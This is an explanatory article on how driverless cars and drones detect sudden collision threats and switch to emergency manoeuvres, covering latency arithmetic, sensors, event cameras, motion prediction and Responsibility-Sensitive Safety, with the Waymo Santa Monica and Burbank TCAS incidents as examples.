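# Emergency threat detection and priority switching in autonomous vehicles and drones

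## The problem and the time available

A driverless car or a drone (an aircraft with no pilot aboard) spends nearly all its working time on some task, such as reaching an address or delivering a parcel. Its nominal planner is the software that drives or flies it towards that goal when nothing is wrong. Emergency threat detection means noticing, within a fraction of a second or at most a few seconds, that the vehicle is about to hit somebody or something. The vehicle must then drop its task and put avoiding harm first, which is called priority switching. It then carries out an emergency manoeuvre, which means braking hard, swerving, climbing or descending to avoid the collision or make it less severe.

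On the morning of 23 January 2026, a Waymo robotaxi with nobody aboard was driving north at 17 mph (27 km/h) near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. Five cars were queuing at a stop sign in the opposite lane. A nine-year-old girl got out of the last one, went round its front and crossed quickly behind a Chevrolet Suburban. The robotaxi braked, hit her near its right headlight and stopped almost at once. She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries. This account is preliminary and comes from *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

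Six months earlier, on 25 July 2025, a Southwest Airlines Boeing 737 was climbing out of Burbank, California, while a Hawker Hunter, an old British fighter jet, descended through 14,500 feet nearby. AeroInside's *Southwest B737 and Military HUNT near Burbank on Jul 25th 2025* reports that they were about 350 feet apart vertically and four nautical miles apart horizontally when the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) in both cockpits signaled the Hunter to climb and the Boeing to descend. The airline said its crew responded to two alerts, which required them to climb and then descend (Fortune, 2025). The Boeing descended about 500 feet before resuming its climb, and two flight attendants needed treatment for injuries. TCAS searches for the radio transponders of other aircraft independently of controllers on the ground (CNN, 2025).

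The two responses differ, but they follow the same steps. Something has to sense the other party and predict where both will be in the next moments. It then has to decide that the danger is great enough to act on, which in practice means that some measure of risk has crossed a threshold. Control passes from the person or system pursuing the trip to the one that will carry out the manoeuvre. The vehicle acts and then recovers, either by returning to its task or by settling into a safe state.

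In Santa Monica, software handled every step until the car stopped. People were involved only in the recovery, when a Waymo agent in Novi, Michigan, called 911 and later gave the car directions to the kerb. Near Burbank, the equipment sensed, predicted and decided, and the pilots handled the remaining steps. Every step before the vehicle acts takes time. The delay between an event and the vehicle's physical response is the vehicle's latency, and on the road it very often determines how bad the outcome is.

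### Stopping distance and impact speed

A car travelling at speed v with latency t covers v·t metres before anything happens. If the brakes then slow it at a steady rate a, it needs a further v²/2a to stop:

distance = v·t + v²/2a

Suppose an obstacle comes into view d metres ahead, closer than that. The car has only d − v·t metres left in which to brake, and it hits at

impact speed = √(v² − 2a(d − v·t))

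This holds as long as braking begins before the impact. If v·t is longer than d, the car arrives at full speed.

A car travelling at a city speed of 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) and braking at 8 m/s², a hard stop on a dry road, needs about 15 m to stop with a latency of 0.2 s and about 33 m with a latency of 1.5 s. In the example below, a pedestrian steps out 12 m ahead of the car. The latencies are illustrations, not measurements of any particular car or driver.

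| Latency | Distance covered before braking | Total stopping distance | Speed on reaching the pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0 m | 12.1 m | 3 km/h |
| 0.2 s | 2.8 m | 14.8 m | 24 km/h |
| 0.5 s | 6.9 m | 19.0 m | 38 km/h |
| 1.5 s | 20.8 m | 32.9 m | 50 km/h, brakes not yet on |

The car with a latency of 0.2 s would need less than three more metres to stop, but it hits at nearly half its original speed. Each metre of braking takes the same amount off v², so the car loses most of its speed in the last few metres. A car that needs just one more metre to stop is still doing 14 km/h. A small delay therefore raises the impact speed most when the car almost manages to stop. The car with a latency of 1.5 s covers the 12 m in 0.86 s, and its brakes would come on more than half a second after the collision.

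The same arithmetic applies to the Santa Monica crash. Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) states that the car slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact, and that a fully attentive human driver, according to the company's own model, would have hit the girl at about 14 mph. If both brake at 8 m/s², the car would have started braking two metres, or roughly a quarter of a second, sooner than the human. That seems a believable advantage for a machine. But the comparison starts both drivers at 17 mph and doesn't address whether that was a sensible speed there.

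Five days after the crash, NHTSA (2026), the US road safety regulator, opened an investigation into whether the car showed appropriate caution so close to a school at drop-off time, with other children, a crossing guard and double-parked vehicles nearby. The crash happened in a 25 mph zone, about 40 feet (12 m) past the end of a 15 mph zone. On Waymo's figures, the car would have stopped short of the girl if it had still been doing 15 mph when she came into view at the same distance. This holds for any latency and braking rate, provided that both stay the same and the braking is steady. Braking distance is then proportional to the drop in the square of the speed, which is 17² − 6² = 253 for slowing from 17 to 6 mph but only 15² = 225 for stopping from 15 mph. On these assumptions, driving 2 mph slower beforehand would have prevented the contact, whereas the advantage over a human driver that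 Waymo reports only made it less severe.

### Why aircraft are different

A car's natural emergency response is to stop, and a stationary car is usually fairly safe. An aeroplane cannot stop in the air, because its wings hold it up only while it moves forward, so it has to get out of the way and keep flying. Multirotors, the small drones with several upward-facing propellers, can hover, but they need some distance to stop from fast forward flight, and hovering uses up the battery, so they still have to land somewhere. Some drones combine both kinds of flight. Flying's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* describes how Amazon's MK30 delivery drone responds to certain failures by changing from forward to vertical flight and scanning for a clear place to land.

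The ability to hover doesn't help a drone avoid an obstacle it hasn't detected. On 1 October 2025, an MK30 flew into a crane in Tolleson, Arizona, that a crew had put up about two hours earlier. While the crane operator was looking into the strike, a second MK30 hit the same crane, according to Unmanned Airspace's *NTSB releases preliminary findings into Amazon drone collision with crane*.

Unlike cars, aircraft can climb or descend to avoid a collision, and they often have more time. If two jets are four nautical miles apart with a closing speed of 600 knots (an illustrative figure), they meet in 24 seconds, against 0.86 s for the car and the pedestrian. That is long enough for a pilot to hear a warning and follow it. But when both aircraft can move up or down, they must not pick the same direction, which is why the equipment near Burbank directed one to climb and the other to descend. Aircraft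 must also avoid the ground. One that dives away from traffic loses height that it may need to clear a hill, and it may have to avoid both at once, when the traffic requires a descent and the hill requires a climb.

### Who is in charge

The time available limits who can be in charge. In an ordinary car with automatic emergency braking, a human driver steers, watches the road and is responsible for the car. The software brakes for a second or two when a collision looks imminent and the driver has braked too little or not at all, then returns control to the driver. Because the intervention is so brief, SAE International, the engineering body whose scale of driving automation runs from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (automation everywhere), does not count emergency braking as driving automation. The driver is the main protection against a collision, and the software has to be right only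 about the few seconds in which it acts.

A Level 4 car does all the driving within a limited area or set of conditions, and if something fails it must reach a safe stop without help from anyone inside. The Waymo car in Santa Monica was a Level 4 car with no safety operator on board. The agent in Michigan could supply information or advice, which the NTSB calls remote assistance, but did not control the brakes. At 50 km/h and a distance of 12 m, no remote human could have done anything useful anyway. The software therefore has to handle emergencies that nobody rehearsed. It cannot simply brake for every possible threat, because the car would then be useless as transport and a hazard to the traffic behind.

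Fighter aircraft have a system closer to emergency braking. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) compares the aircraft's projected path with a digital map of the terrain and starts a recovery "at the last instant", according to AFRL, the US Air Force laboratory that developed it with Lockheed Martin. Unlike TCAS, which tells the pilot what to do, Auto GCAS takes the controls. It works even if the pilot is distracted or unconscious, but the pilot can override it, according to Defence Blog. *Auto-GCAS Saves Unconscious F-16 Pilot* (Jackman, 2016) reports one rescue of an unconscious pilot. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. These are the developer's own counts, but when the pilot was unconscious, there is little doubt that the system saved the aircraft. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber,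 2024) describes the same team's work on automatically avoiding other aircraft and on combining this with ground collision avoidance.

The answer is less settled for drones. Under current US rules, a small drone must give way to all other aircraft, and its operator must keep it in sight unless the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grants a waiver. The FAA had approved more than 1,000 waivers for flight beyond the operator's sight by December 2025, according to *Transforming Aviation* (2026), a report by the US Congress's auditors, the GAO. Most of these waivers rely on a receiver for ADS-B, the signal many crewed aircraft use to broadcast their position. The receiver only detects aircraft, so an operator who may be miles away has to steer the drone clear by hand, although some drones carry software that makes the avoiding move automatically. Two drones with identical sensors can therefore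 have quite different latencies, because in one the warning has to reach a person and a command has to come back.

The FAA's proposed rule for routine flights of this kind, known as Part 108, relies more on software than on pilots. The agency writes in the preamble that "the role of the pilot has and will continue to decrease" (quoted in DroneXL, 2025). Flight coordinators would give high-level commands through an automated system and would not control the drone directly. Industry groups objected that this effectively rules out traditional piloting, the law firm DLA Piper (2025) reported. The proposal would also change right-of-way rules so that, in some circumstances, a crewed aircraft that does not broadcast its position would have to yield to the drone. The final rule was still under government review on 3 December 2026, four days before the legal deadline, according to *FAA Approaches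 December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026).

### A change of plan and a switch of priority

Many reactions to danger involve no priority switch. When a car slows for a queue, gives a cyclist more room or drives round a closed street, the nominal planner still controls it. The planner rules out unsafe plans and chooses among the rest according to how well they serve the trip. In a priority switch, the vehicle suspends the task and acts without regard to progress towards the destination until the danger has passed.

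In their survey *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) define a contingency as a safety-relevant event that can be modeled as a jump between discrete modes. Examples include an actuator failing or a vehicle emerging from behind an obstruction. Small sensor noise is different because it varies continuously within one mode. Noise may require a little more margin, whereas a jump can change which positions and speeds are safe, or how the vehicle responds to its controls.

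In their model of a vehicle that reacts to such jumps, a supervisor sits between the nominal controller and the wheels. It takes in the vehicle's state, the current mode and the command that the nominal controller proposes, and it outputs the command that the vehicle follows. One way to build a supervisor is run-time assurance, in which small monitors watch complex software and a simpler trusted controller takes over when needed. The supervisor may correct a command just enough to keep the vehicle safe while the task continues, or it may end the task and bring the vehicle to a minimal risk condition, usually a stop in a suitable place. The Southwest flight fits neither description neatly, because its crew suspended the climb briefly, then resumed it and landed in Las Vegas about nine minutes early.

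There is also a mathematical reason why even a better nominal planner would still need the switch. Zheng and colleagues define planning as finding the lowest-cost policy among those that keep the vehicle safe with at least a required probability. To stay safe, a supervisor tries to keep the vehicle inside a control-invariant set. From every state in such a set, at least one available command leads to another state in the set. A car approaching a stationary obstacle is inside such a set as long as the gap is at least the stopping distance, v·t + v²/2a. At 50 km/h with a pedestrian 12 m ahead, the car is already outside the set, and if there is no room to swerve, no command will avoid the collision. A planner that chooses only among safe trips then has no options left. The vehicle needs a different objective, such as minimizing impact speed, and software that is ready to act on it at once.

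## Detecting a sudden threat

For the vehicle, an emergency begins when a sensor picks up light, radio waves or sound from an obstacle and software detects that something is in the way. Driverless cars mostly rely on cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Each type of sensor measures something different and fails in different conditions.

### What the sensors measure

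A camera records how much light arrives from each direction. The image has fine detail and colour but no distances, so software has to infer them from a second camera, movement between frames or the usual size of objects. *Low-latency automotive vision with event cameras* (Gehrig and Scaramuzza, 2024) reports that cameras in driver assistance systems take 30 to 45 frames per second, which leaves blind gaps of 22 to 33 ms. In the dark a camera needs a longer exposure, which blurs anything that moves. Low sun or oncoming headlights can wash out part of the picture.

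A lidar times the echoes of its own laser pulses, so it works as well at night as by day. Light travels 30 cm in a nanosecond, so an echo that returns after 200 ns comes from 30 m away. *A Faster and More Reliable Middleware for Autonomous Driving Systems* (He and Shi, 2025) describes a test car whose lidar has 64 beams and scans ten times a second, with 115,200 points per scan. If each scan covers a full circle, that is one point per beam every 0.2 degrees, or every 17 cm at a distance of 50 m, and a cable can fall between the points. Fog and spray scatter the pulses, and dark surfaces return little light. False lidar readings in rain contributed to the crashes of two Amazon test drones.

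Radar does the same with radio waves, which work in darkness and pass through fog and most rain. It also measures speed directly, because an approaching object raises the frequency of the echo, while a camera has to compare at least two frames. But radar is poor at telling directions apart, so the echo from a pedestrian may merge with that of a parked car next to them. The frequency shift also measures only motion towards or away from the sensor, so a child running straight across the road produces nearly the same shift as a lamp post at the same spot. Older driver assistance systems often ignored echoes from stationary objects, because bridges, signs and drain covers produce so many of them.

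Because each sensor has different weaknesses, most driverless cars combine their data, which engineers call fusion. The software can detect objects in each sensor's data separately and then match them, or it can combine the measurements before detecting objects. Waymo's software matches lidar distances to the corresponding camera pixels, according to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*. Combining the measurements first allows two weak signals to add up to a detection that neither sensor would support alone. Detecting objects separately makes it easier to tell which sensor was wrong.

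A vehicle that combines sensors has to synchronise their measurements. At 50 km/h, a camera image and a lidar point taken 50 ms apart are misaligned by 0.7 m. Designers also need a rule for when sensors disagree. If the vehicle reacts only when two sensors agree, it makes fewer false activations (emergency manoeuvres without a real danger), but it also misses any threat that either sensor misses.

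### A latency budget

He and Shi measured an average of 522 ms from sensor data to a decision in their car, which ran Autoware, an open-source driving system. Their measurements left out the wait before the lidar beam next points at a new object and the time the brakes take to build up pressure. The table adds half a lidar scan for the first, which is the average wait, and an assumed 150 ms for the second.

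| Stage | Average delay | Distance at 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Lidar beam reaches the object | 50 ms | 0.7 m |
| Preparing the sensor data | 91 ms | 1.3 m |
| Working out the car's own position | 31 ms | 0.4 m |
| Perceiving the surroundings | 281 ms | 3.9 m |
| Planning | 119 ms | 1.7 m |
| Brakes build up pressure (assumed) | 150 ms | 2.1 m |
| Total | 722 ms | about 10 m |

If a pedestrian stepped out 12 m ahead, as in the earlier example, this car would, at its average decision time, have 2 m left for braking and would hit the pedestrian at about 46 km/h. One decision in a hundred took longer than 1,037 ms. The car covers 14 m in that time, so it would reach the pedestrian before its software had made a decision.

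Passing data between programs took about 369 of the 522 ms, far more than analysing the scene, because the programs converted, copied and queued the data at each step. To reduce this delay, He and Shi keep sensor data in shared memory and overwrite old frames with new ones, since a fresh frame matters more in an emergency than a complete record. They installed this system only in the module that works out the car's position, where it raised the rate from 7.5 to 9.5 updates per second. Their figure of 290 ms for the whole chain is partly projected from that result.

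Autoware is a poor guide to commercial robotaxis, and its delay is far above the 100 ms that *A Containerized Microservice Architecture for a ROS 2 Autonomous Driving Software* (2024) gives as the typical acceptable limit. But the same pattern appears in a much smaller vehicle, the model car in *A Hardware-Partitioned micro-ROS Mini-Vehicle for Operator-Supervised Neural Driving* (2026). Its median delay from capturing an image to commanding the motors was 59.5 ms, of which the neural network accounted for only 2.5 ms. Most of the rest was sensor readout and Wi-Fi, so a faster neural network would leave most of the delay in place, as it would in Autoware.

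Detection can take longer when a person is partly hidden or poorly lit, because one frame may not be enough to confirm that someone is there. Gehrig and Scaramuzza put this added delay at up to 0.1 to 0.5 s, and a car at 50 km/h travels 6.9 m in half a second.

### Things of no known class

Many detectors learn from images in which people have drawn boxes around objects from a fixed list of classes, such as cars, pedestrians and cyclists. Such a detector may miss a mattress or an overturned lorry in the road, or label it differently from frame to frame. Unstable labels are harmful because software often uses them to predict how an object will move. Before the fatal Uber crash in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, the test car's software kept relabelling a woman pushing a bicycle and discarded her earlier positions each time.

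A car doesn't need to know what something is in order to avoid it. An occupancy grid divides the space around the vehicle into cells and estimates, for each one, the probability that it contains something solid. Each lidar return is evidence that the cell where the pulse ended is occupied and that the cells it crossed are empty. The update follows Bayes' rule:

new odds = old odds × P(reading if occupied) / P(reading if empty)

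Suppose a return is 7/3 times as likely from an occupied cell as from an empty one, and a cell starts with a 10% probability of being occupied. One return raises this to 21%, a second to 38% and a third to 59%. With one return per scan and ten scans a second, the third arrives 0.2 s after the first, by which time a car at 50 km/h has travelled 2.8 m. In practice, several returns often land in the same cell in one scan, which raises the probability faster. Designers can also set a minimum occupancy probability for each cell, so that fewer returns are needed to mark it as occupied, but then stray echoes cause more false alarms.

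Free-space detection identifies road surface that the car can safely drive on and treats everything else as undrivable, including a hole, which an occupancy grid may miss because there is nothing solid in it. Newer systems use neural networks trained to estimate occupancy or free space from camera images. These networks don't have to classify an object to detect it, but they can still fail on a scene unlike anything in their training data.

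Even one camera can give a warning without a label or a distance. An object of width W at distance D fills an angle of roughly W/D. If it approaches at speed v, this angle grows at a rate of Wv/D². Dividing the angle by its growth rate gives

(W/D) / (Wv/D²) = D/v

which is the time to collision, meaning the time until two objects meet if both keep their present speed and direction. The width cancels out. A shape 40 pixels wide that grows by 2 pixels per frame will arrive in 20 frames, or 0.67 s at 30 frames per second. But if the software measures the growth as 1 pixel instead of 2, the answer doubles, so the method is least reliable for distant objects, which grow slowly.

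Labels are still useful because an occupied cell may contain only a plastic bag or steam from a manhole, and a car that brakes hard for either endangers the traffic behind it. Labels also help predict movement, since a child and a bollard may fill the same number of cells but only the child is likely to move. It seems safer to treat anything solid as an obstacle at first and adjust the response once it is labelled than to wait for the label.

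### Event cameras

An event camera attacks the delay at its source. It takes no frames. Each pixel works independently and sends a signal, called an event, when its brightness has changed enough since the last one:

p · [L(now) − L(at the last event)] > C

Here L is the logarithm of the brightness, C is a threshold, and p is +1 if the pixel got brighter and −1 if it got darker. Because L is a logarithm, a pixel reacts to relative changes in brightness, so the same threshold works in bright and dim light. *Sensors in Self-Driving Vehicles* reports a time resolution of 1 to 10 microseconds for event cameras and a refresh time of 10 to 100 milliseconds for ordinary cameras. Event cameras can also handle scenes whose brightest parts are at least a million times brighter than the darkest, compared with about a thousand times for ordinary cameras. However, they don't measure absolute brightness,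 and they produce almost no data when nothing in the scene changes.

When a drone moves, the whole background produces events, and the software has to find the few that come from a thrown ball. In *EVDodgeNet*, Sanket, Parameshwara and colleagues (2019) used small neural networks to estimate the drone's motion and that of other objects separately. They trained the networks in simulation, and the real drone dodged 70% of obstacles in tests that included unknown shapes and low light.

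Falanga, Kleber and Scaramuzza (2020), in *Dynamic obstacle avoidance for quadrotors with event cameras*, relied instead on the precise timing of the events. Their software used the drone's motion sensors to work out where events from a stationary background should fall, and treated clusters of events that did not fit as moving obstacles. It then used a simple rule to steer the drone away from them. The algorithm had a latency of 3.5 ms, and the drone avoided objects at relative speeds of up to 10 m/s, indoors and outdoors. According to the University of Zurich's announcement, the drone avoided a ball thrown at that speed from three metres away more than 90% of the time.

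The ball takes 0.3 s to arrive. A drone with a latency of 3.5 ms has to accelerate sideways at 6.8 m/s² to move 30 cm out of the way by then. With a latency of 100 ms, it would need 15 m/s², about one and a half times the acceleration of gravity, and it would still have to tilt before it could move. For a small drone and a fast object at close range, a few tens of milliseconds of latency can determine whether the manoeuvre is possible.

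Gehrig and Scaramuzza applied the idea to cars. They paired an event camera with an ordinary one running at 20 frames per second. One neural network analyses each image, and another updates the result whenever an event arrives, recomputing only the parts that the event affects. The pair has a perceptual latency, which covers only the time until the sensor reads out a change, of 0.2 ms. This matches a camera running at 5,000 frames per second, but the pair produces only 4% more data than a camera running at 45 frames per second. The program needed about ten thousand times less computation than comparable methods but ran only 3.7 times faster, because present-day processors are not built for such scattered updates.

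The test used recorded drives, so it involved no actual braking. Fifty milliseconds after an image, a detector that used only that image had lost 10.8 points on a standard 100-point accuracy score. It lost 6.4 points if it assumed that objects kept moving in a straight line, and the combined system lost none. However, the comparison left out objects that appeared or disappeared between images, which matter most in an emergency. The paper shows individual scenes in which events revealed a car before the next image did.

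In the earlier example, a car with a latency of 0.2 s hits the pedestrian at 24 km/h. An event camera could save at most 33 ms over a 30-frame-per-second camera by removing the blind gap, which would lower the impact speed to 22 km/h. That reduction is worthwhile, but He and Shi estimate that their car could save about seven times as much time by passing data around more efficiently.

Later work has cut the drone's delay further and extended the method to stationary obstacles. *Towards Low-Latency Event-based Obstacle Avoidance on a FPGA-Drone* (Bonazzi, Vogt and colleagues, 2025) reports an end-to-end delay of 2.14 ms, including 1 ms for collecting events and 0.94 ms for the neural network. *Skyshield* (2025) presents a method for detecting obstacles less than a millimetre thick. In a single picture a wire is a faint line, but as the drone moves, the wire's two edges produce adjacent bands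 of brightening and darkening pixels, which a network can detect.

Stationary obstacles are harder to detect because software that filters out the drone's own motion filters them out too, as *An End-to-end Flight Control Network for High-speed UAV Obstacle Avoidance* (2026) points out. In *Monocular Event-Based Vision for Obstacle Avoidance with a Quadrotor*, Bhattacharya, Cannici and colleagues (2024) were the first to avoid them with a single event camera. They trained a network to estimate depth from events, and their drone flew indoors, outdoors and in the dark. In *Learning Event-based Obstacle Avoidance via Differentiable Simulation*, Shou, Ren and colleagues (2026) trained a network to turn events directly into acceleration commands, without estimating depth. Their drone passed a single obstacle in seven of eight flights with a measurement of its own speed, and in all three flights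 without one. It also flew in light as dim as 5.8 lux, about the level of a poorly lit street.

These samples are very small, and nothing in the room moved. Shou and colleagues' system also collects events for 67 ms before each decision, which is longer than the gap between frames of an ordinary car camera. The system benefits from the sensor's performance in poor light but loses most of the sensor's speed. The most recent results therefore don't show that a drone can dodge both a wall and a ball with a latency of a few milliseconds. *Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments* (2026) describes a step in that direction, a system that adds a depth sensor to the event camera and tracks moving obstacles in three dimensions.

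### Traffic in the air

When detecting other aircraft, range matters much more than saving milliseconds. The easiest aircraft to detect are those equipped to transmit radio signals for this purpose, which regulators call cooperative traffic. A transponder replies to radio interrogations, and the delay of the reply gives the distance. ADS-B needs no interrogation, since the aircraft broadcasts its satellite-derived position and velocity about once a second. A drone can receive these broadcasts from many kilometres away, through cloud and darkness, with a light, cheap receiver.

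But a receiver can't detect an aircraft that doesn't transmit. Many gliders, balloons and paragliders and some older light aircraft carry no transmitter, birds never do, and equipment can fail or be off. To detect this non-cooperative traffic, the drone needs its own sensor or help from one on the ground. The table compares the options for a light aircraft flying straight at a hovering drone at 60 m/s (117 knots). The ranges are illustrative round numbers, and real ones vary widely with the equipment, the weather and the aircraft.

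| Method | Range | Warning time | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADS-B receiver | 20 km | 5.5 minutes | Aircraft that do not transmit |
| Small radar | 3 km | 50 s | Weight, power, echoes from the ground |
| Cameras | 1.5 km | 25 s | Cloud, glare, darkness |
| Microphones | 2 km | 27 s | Wind, the drone's own noise, quiet aircraft |

Radar measures distance and closing speed directly, but the strength of the echo falls with the fourth power of the distance. Doubling the range therefore takes sixteen times the transmit power if nothing else changes, which is a heavy load for a small battery.

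Cameras are lighter, but at 2 km a light aircraft with an 11 m wingspan is only about 21 pixels wide in an image with 4,000 pixels across 60 degrees, and its body is two or three pixels tall. If both aircraft fly straight, one on a collision course stays at the same place in the image and only grows larger, so software that looks for movement across the background may not detect it until late.

Microphones can listen in all directions and don't need daylight, but their warning is always late because sound takes time to arrive. It takes almost six seconds to travel 2 km, and by then the aircraft is about 350 m closer. This delay is why the microphones in the table, despite their longer range, give only two seconds more warning than the cameras. They also give a rough direction rather than a precise position, so they are better for an early alert than for choosing an escape route.

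Even the shortest of these warning times is far longer than the 0.86 s the car has before it reaches the pedestrian. A drone can spend a second or two confirming a detection if it first detects the threat from far enough away.

### Fast and slow paths

Some dangers cannot be recognised by detecting solid objects alone. Waymo gives the example of a burning vehicle beside lanes that are physically clear. A system that detected only solid objects would classify those lanes as passable. Developers have turned to vision-language models to recognise such scenes, because these models analyse images using general knowledge learnt from pictures and text.

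Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a system that uses both kinds of perception. A sensor fusion encoder supports rapid reactions by combining camera, lidar and radar data into objects and other features. A vision-language model, trained using Google's Gemini, uses camera data to interpret rare and complicated scenes, and may prompt the car to turn round or take another route. Both feed a decoder that predicts what other road users will do and generates the car's path. A separate validation layer then checks the path. Waymo (2026) describes the same division, with sensor fusion for real-time control and the vision-language model for deliberate reasoning.

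The split between the two paths is meant to save time. Models like Gemini produce their answers piece by piece, and Understanding AI notes that this can make response times long and unpredictable. Waymo's co-CEO Dmitri Dolgov told the publication that "milliseconds really matter" when something appears from behind a parked car. Waymo's account gives no latency for either path, so outsiders can't check how much time the split saves.

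Waymo also told Axios that pure end-to-end systems, in which one neural network turns sensor data directly into steering commands, do not meet its safety bar (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026). Waymo has a commercial interest in that conclusion, since its rivals Tesla and Wayve are pursuing such systems. But Wayve's own design includes a "safety expert sub-system", according to Understanding AI, and Wayve has written about training an emergency reflex, so the rivals may disagree less on this point than their marketing suggests.

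*SWIFT* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a driving system in which a slow model learns from video how scenes develop and a fast model plans the car's path. The slow model is a video model, not a vision-language model, but it poses the same timing problem. It takes 942 ms to process an update, so its information about the scene is between 1.0 and 1.9 s old whenever the fast model uses it. The fast model also receives the current camera images and makes a decision in 110 ms.

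In simulated emergency braking scenarios, the whole system succeeded 88% of the time. When Wang and colleagues blocked the current images without retraining anything, this fell to 62%. Some of that drop may come from removing an input that a network had learnt to expect, so the test probably overstates how much worse a purely slow system would be. However, the standard version of the benchmark pauses the simulated world while the car decides, which gives slow systems an advantage. One competitor that needs 2.5 s per decision still scored 80% on emergency braking, although on a real road at 50 km/h it would have driven 35 m before responding.

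With the pedestrian 12 m ahead, the slow model's update would finish after the collision, as would the answer from a vision-language model that takes a second or more. Only the fast path can act in time. The slow path can help when a hazard is recognisable earlier. A car at 50 km/h that detects a burning vehicle 100 m ahead has seven seconds to respond. Similarly, a model that recognises a school at drop-off time could slow the car before any child steps into the road.

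## Predicting movement and allowing for what is hidden

A detector gives a person's position at one moment, but whether the car hits that person depends on where both will be a second or two later. The software must therefore predict where everyone it has detected will move. It must also allow for people it can't detect yet because they are hidden behind a van or a queue of cars.

### Three kinds of forecast

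The simplest forecast assumes that a road user will keep moving at its current velocity, so it adds velocity multiplied by time to the current position. Time to collision relies on the same assumption. The forecast needs almost no computing and is accurate over short periods because nobody can change speed instantly. If a road user starts to accelerate or brake at a steady rate a, the forecast is wrong by ½at² after t seconds. For a car ahead that brakes from 20 m/s at 4 m/s², the error is half a metre after half a second but 18 m after three seconds. The method misses dangers that begin with a change of motion. For example, a child standing on the kerb has a velocity of zero, so the predicted position is still on the kerb, and a car relying on this forecast would not slow down in case she stepped out.

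Learned forecasts come from neural networks trained on recorded traffic. They give several possible futures, each with a probability. For the child on the kerb, a network might put 97% on her staying there and 3% on her stepping out. Averaging the futures into one forecast can mislead the car, because if a cyclist might pass an obstacle on the left or the right, the average path runs straight into it. Zheng and colleagues describe how these systems have developed. LookOut, from 2021, built alternative plans from several forecasts, but it assumed that the car's actions would not affect other road users. Later systems make the forecast depend on the car's own plan, since a driver in the next lane is less likely to pull across if the car is closing the gap.

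A planner that relies on learned forecasts can miss dangers if it ignores futures that seem unlikely. Zheng and colleagues suggest, as an illustration, that software could treat a behaviour as settled once its probability exceeds 0.95. A car with a 96% forecast probability of staying in its lane would meet that threshold, but even if the forecast is correct, on average one such car in 25 will leave it. The forecast probability may also be wrong, particularly for behaviour that was rare in the training data.

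A worst-case reachable set contains every position that a road user could reach by a given time, within stated limits on speed and acceleration, without assigning probabilities to those positions. If a child can run at 3 m/s in any direction, her reachable set after t seconds is a circle with a radius of 3t metres. The method accounts for every movement within those limits, but it can make the car extremely cautious.

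Suppose the child needs T seconds to get from the kerb into the car's path. To be certain that its front won't hit her, the car must always be able either to stop short of her or to get past before she arrives. It covers v·T metres in that time, so its stopping distance, v·t + v²/2a, must not be longer than that. This gives a maximum speed of

v = 2a(T − t)

With braking at 8 m/s² and a latency of 0.2 s, the car could pass a child at up to 46 km/h if the child is standing 3 m from its path, 27 km/h at 2 m, and 8 km/h at 1 m. A car that followed this rule for every pedestrian would crawl along most shopping streets. In the extreme case, every route might lead to a collision with somebody, so the vehicle doesn't move. Researchers call this the frozen robot problem.

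Computing reachable sets exactly also becomes impractical at about five dimensions, according to Zheng and colleagues, unless engineers can split the problem into simpler parts. A grid with 100 values per dimension has 100 million cells in four dimensions and a trillion in six. Practical systems therefore use approximations or assume that other people obey the traffic rules. That assumption makes the sets small enough to manage, but the guarantee no longer holds when somebody breaks a rule.

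### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, a maker of driver assistance technology, proposed a systematic way to choose such limits. They called their model Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). Their starting point is that no car can be absolutely safe. A car surrounded by traffic on a motorway can't stop another car from hitting it, and it can avoid such positions only by staying parked.

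Their goal is therefore a car that never causes a collision and can compensate for reasonable mistakes by others. This is how they interpret the duty of care in tort law, the law of civil wrongs such as negligence. They turn it into five rules, including not hitting anyone from behind, not cutting in recklessly and being careful where visibility is limited.

The rule about hitting from behind becomes a minimum following distance. In the worst case, the car in front suddenly brakes as hard as it can while the car behind is still speeding up:

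d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)² / 2b − v_f² / 2B

- d is the smallest safe gap between the front of the following car and the rear of the lead car. If the formula gives a negative number, d is zero.
- v_r is the speed of the following (rear) car, and v_f is the speed of the lead (front) car.
- ρ is the following car's response time.
- a is the greatest acceleration the following car might have during that time.
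- b is the weakest braking that the following car will then apply.
- B is the hardest braking that the rule expects of the lead car.

For example, two cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), one behind the other. The following car accelerates at a = 2 m/s² during its response time of ρ = 0.5 s, then brakes at b = 4 m/s². The lead car brakes at B = 8 m/s². During the response time, the following car travels 10 m, plus 0.25 m because it is accelerating, and reaches 21 m/s. It then needs 21²/(2 × 4) = 55.1 m to stop, while the lead car stops in 20²/(2 × 8) = 25 m. The safe gap is 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25 = 40.4 m, or about two seconds of driving at 20 m/s.

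When the gap falls below this distance, the following car has ρ seconds to start braking at a rate of at least b, and it must keep braking until the gap is safe again. If the following car has already stopped, it must not set off. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car that always follows these rules never hits the car in front. Each time the gap becomes too small, either it becomes safe again or the following car stops without touching the lead car, and the same argument then applies from that point.

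The calculation needs little computing power because the software can treat each neighbouring car separately and apply the strictest of the resulting limits. For cars that approach each other head-on, the rule adds the two stopping distances instead of subtracting one from the other. Two cars with the values above would need 131 m if both brake at 4 m/s². *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) gives formal proofs of both the same-direction and head-on rules.

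The main criticism is that the assumed limits decide the result. The table changes one of them at a time.

| Change to the assumptions | Safe gap at 20 m/s |
|---|---|
| None | 40 m |
| Response time of 0.3 s | 34 m |
| Following car brakes at 8 m/s² | 13 m |
| Lead car can stop instantly | 65 m |
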